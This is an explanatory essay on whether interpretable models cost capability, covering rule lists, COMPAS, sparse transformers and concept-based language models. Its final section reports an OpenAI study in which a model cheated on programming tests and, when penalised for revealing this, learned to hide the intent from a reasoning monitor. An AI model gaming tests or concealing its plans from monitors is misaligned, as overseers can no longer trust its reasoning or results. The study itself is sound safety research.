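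Another example is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. She reports that it performed as well as the black boxes, and it won a prize.

These examples refute the claim that a readable model must be less capable. They are weaker evidence about how often the loss in capability is near zero, because many come from Rudin's own projects and she is unusually good at building readable models. In a less favourable case described in Nautilus, Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

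### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin's explanation for her results uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here f* is the best model in F, and ε is the extra loss someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time. Requiring an interpretable model raises the loss by at most ε if and only if this set contains one.

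A large set of good models is more likely to contain an interpretable one. If each model independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being close to a simple rule list, the chance of finding at least one such model would be 1% among 10 models and over 99% among 5,000. Real models are not independent, and thousands of slight variations on one complicated model would help very little. Rudin's argument therefore works only if the good models are diverse as well as numerous. She suspects that they often are, because very different methods frequently do about equally well on the same data.

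The set tends to be large when outcomes are hard to predict and data are limited. If a model is wrong about 35% of the time on 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves its measured error rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Nobody can tell the best model from one that is a point worse, so there is little reason to prefer a complicated one.

This argument is less encouraging for language models. Developers train and test them on so much text that they can measure very small differences in loss, and those differences can matter. A single word or pixel is also far less informative to a reader than a column headed "age". An interpretable language model needs meaningful units to reason with, and someone has to create them or get the network to learn them.

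### Predicting re-arrest with three rules

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
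2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the two models produce false alarms and missed arrests at similar rates on the Broward County data. Neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time on records from the same county, and that a formula using only age and number of past convictions was correct about 67% of the time.

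The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with only age, sex and number of prior offences has a 3% chance. The list's harshness is also easy to see. Its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no earlier offence, and a defence lawyer can object to that. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.

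This comparison shows that COMPAS gained no accuracy from being secret, but it did not test rules against a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The FICO competition is better evidence of how interpretable models compare with neural networks.

CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

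If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to skip most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute, but such searches can be much harder on other data. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more effort and expertise to build, but thinks this is worthwhile when a mistake could take away someone's freedom.

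### A false lesson about asthma

A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Nautilus reported the case, drawing on an account by the researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues. Neural networks were the most accurate method. But another method produced readable rules, one of which was to send home patients who also had asthma.

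This would have been dangerous, since asthma makes pneumonia worse. The hospital's policy was to send patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where they rarely had severe complications, so the records made asthma look protective. Caruana and his colleagues concluded that if the rules reflected this pattern, the neural networks certainly did too.

The networks' higher accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which model would be best for patients. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients have asthma, and 3 of them develop severe complications in intensive care, but 20 would at home. A model that classifies all 100 as low-risk is wrong about only 3, according to the records. If doctors correct it to classify them all as high-risk, it is wrong about 97, so its measured accuracy falls by 4.7 percentage points. But the correction prevents 17 severe complications. By the cost of interpretability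 defined above, the corrected model would still be worse, because L comes from the hospital's records.

A supporter of performance could reply that the hospital only needed to examine the readable model, not use it. This would help, because training a set of rules on the same data as a network takes little computation and may expose faults in the data. But doctors would still have to remove the false lesson from the network, which is much harder than deleting a rule. Caruana's group has also built readable models that add up a separate contribution from each fact about a patient, and in 2015 it reported that these were about as accurate as opaque ones on pneumonia data.

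### Images

Rudin's group has tried to extend her argument to images with networks that compare parts of a picture to examples from training. To identify a bird, such a network might match its head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and its throat and feathers to other examples. It then adds up the similarities, weighting some more than others, and chooses the species with the highest total. The network bases its answer on these comparisons, whereas a post hoc explanation might not describe how the answer was reached.

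Rudin reported in 2018 that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train. In the Quanta Magazine interview, she says her team lost no accuracy on standard image tests and has applied the approach to mammograms and recordings of brain activity.

But people can read only the last part of the calculation. A neural network still computes how similar two patches are, and a doctor may not know whether it matched two breast scans because of the shape of a mass or the brightness of the film. Including models like this in G reduces the capability lost by requiring interpretability, partly because they are held to a weaker standard of interpretability than a rule list.

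### Language models with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inside of a language model readable by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

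The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

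Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and chooses two if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure from the mechanism in this way is a small example of what Mitchell hopes for.

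In these experiments, models with more weights set to zero had smaller circuits but a higher loss than others of the same total size. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. In the scaling-law example, a hundredfold difference in computation accounted for the entire gap between losses of 2.13 and 1.91. A company with a fixed budget would therefore get a much weaker model by choosing a sparse one, even if a sparse model could match a dense one with unlimited computing power.

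OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, a summary for the public, suggests that larger models can be both capable and interpretable. In the paper itself, Gao and colleagues are more cautious and write that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They hope to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3 and use it to learn what to look for in stronger ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's neuron for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. If this works more generally, people could study a readable model while using a capable one.

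A small circuit can also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, also found small circuits, but the same procedure found one for a nonsense task. A circuit of about 30 nodes could follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when" with over 95% accuracy, although there is no reason to expect a model to have learned this. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Removing nodes can evidently build a method from the network's parts as well as find one the network already uses. This is a problem with the procedure, not with sparse training, and the replication removed nodes slightly differently from OpenAI.

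Later work supports the idea that sparse networks are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in a sparse network, which is not true of a dense one.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In each layer of their main model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at a time. In a detection test like the one Tigges and colleagues used, AI-written descriptions of its neurons led to the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach that loss. Their formula suggests that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a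 layer only about 2.3 times as wide. But they fitted it to five-layer models trained on short stories for children, so it may not hold for large models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, reports that sparse training still takes substantially more computation and that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Another approach makes a model's attention sparse after ordinary training, to try to preserve its performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 shared only about 40–50% of their most important attention components on two tasks. An explanation of the sparse version may therefore not apply to the original.

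### Language models built around named concepts

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is much larger, with 8 billion parameters, but people can read less of it. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model represents text using about 33,000 concepts that people can name, about 100,000 more that it discovered in training, and a remainder for everything else. The score of each possible next word is the sum of their contributions. For example, the word "goal" might have a score of 5, with 3 from a concept called "football", 1.5 from a discovered concept and 0.5 from the remainder. A user who removes "football" at this final step can work out in advance that the score will fall to exactly 2.

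People can read the concepts and their effects on the output, but a largely ordinary network determines which concepts are present. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) state in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that they do not claim people can understand the entire model. They also warn that a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. After instruction training, 89% of the output's content came from concepts, but this figure includes the discovered concepts, which nobody named beforehand.

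Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation, to measure how much the concepts reduced performance. The reduction was small and did not grow with model size. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that readable language models can scale, although Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 forecast from the smaller models. The team also tried removing the unexplained remainder, which made the last step fully readable in the sense that everything passed through concepts. The model became noticeably weaker, so they kept the remainder.

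Steerling-8B's test scores are harder to interpret. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58% and the best of them, OLMo 2, got 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 55.4% for LLaMA 3. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation and the Steerling team lowered some scores by mistakenly hiding too much of the text late in training. Comparing Steerling-8B with an identical model without the concepts would measure their effect, but the team made that comparison only at smaller sizes.

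Training Steerling-8B took about a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020. No one has tested whether a frontier model could be built this way at an acceptable cost.

### What control costs

Developers can make a model more controllable without making it more interpretable, and this may also reduce its capability. In 2023, OpenAI measured how training from human feedback affected GPT-4. The model's average score on a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% before the training to 74.0% after it. But the probabilities it assigned to its answers became a much less accurate guide to how often those answers were correct. The training made GPT-4 easier to direct but, in this respect, harder to predict. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so these results may not apply to current models.

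Madsen and colleagues more recently measured another kind of control, steering, in Steerling-8B. Steering means strengthening or weakening a concept inside the model while it writes. They chose 72 concepts at random and had an AI judge score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
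| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. At first, steering failed to produce about a third of the concepts, however strongly the researchers applied it. They then trained the model to respond to steering, and in a controlled comparison this barely changed its average score on five capability tests (52.0% before and 51.9% after). Steering still reduced the quality of the text compared with prompting.

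Guide Labs says steering could replace thousands of safety-training examples. These tests do not show this, because making a model write about a random topic is much easier than stopping it from helping a determined criminal. A safety test would have to include people trying to get around the control.

### When readable reasoning stops being informative

The most capable models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that anyone can read. This often improves performance, and it requires no named concepts or sparse weights. That suggests readability and capability can go together, but the text is useful for supervision only if it reveals what the model is doing, and training can change whether it does.

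Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a model on programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated this plan in its reasoning, so a second AI model that read the reasoning could catch it. The researchers then added a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention, so the penalty would have seemed to work to anyone who read only the reasoning.

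The likely explanation is that a model can avoid such a penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating, and training rewards both. The reasoning remained readable but became a worse guide to the model's behaviour. The experiment covered only programming tasks, but the same incentive exists whenever developers penalise what a model writes about its plans.

Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the content of a model's reasoning. The drawback is that a developer who sees a plan to cheat in that reasoning has to leave it unpunished and find the cheating in the model's actions instead.
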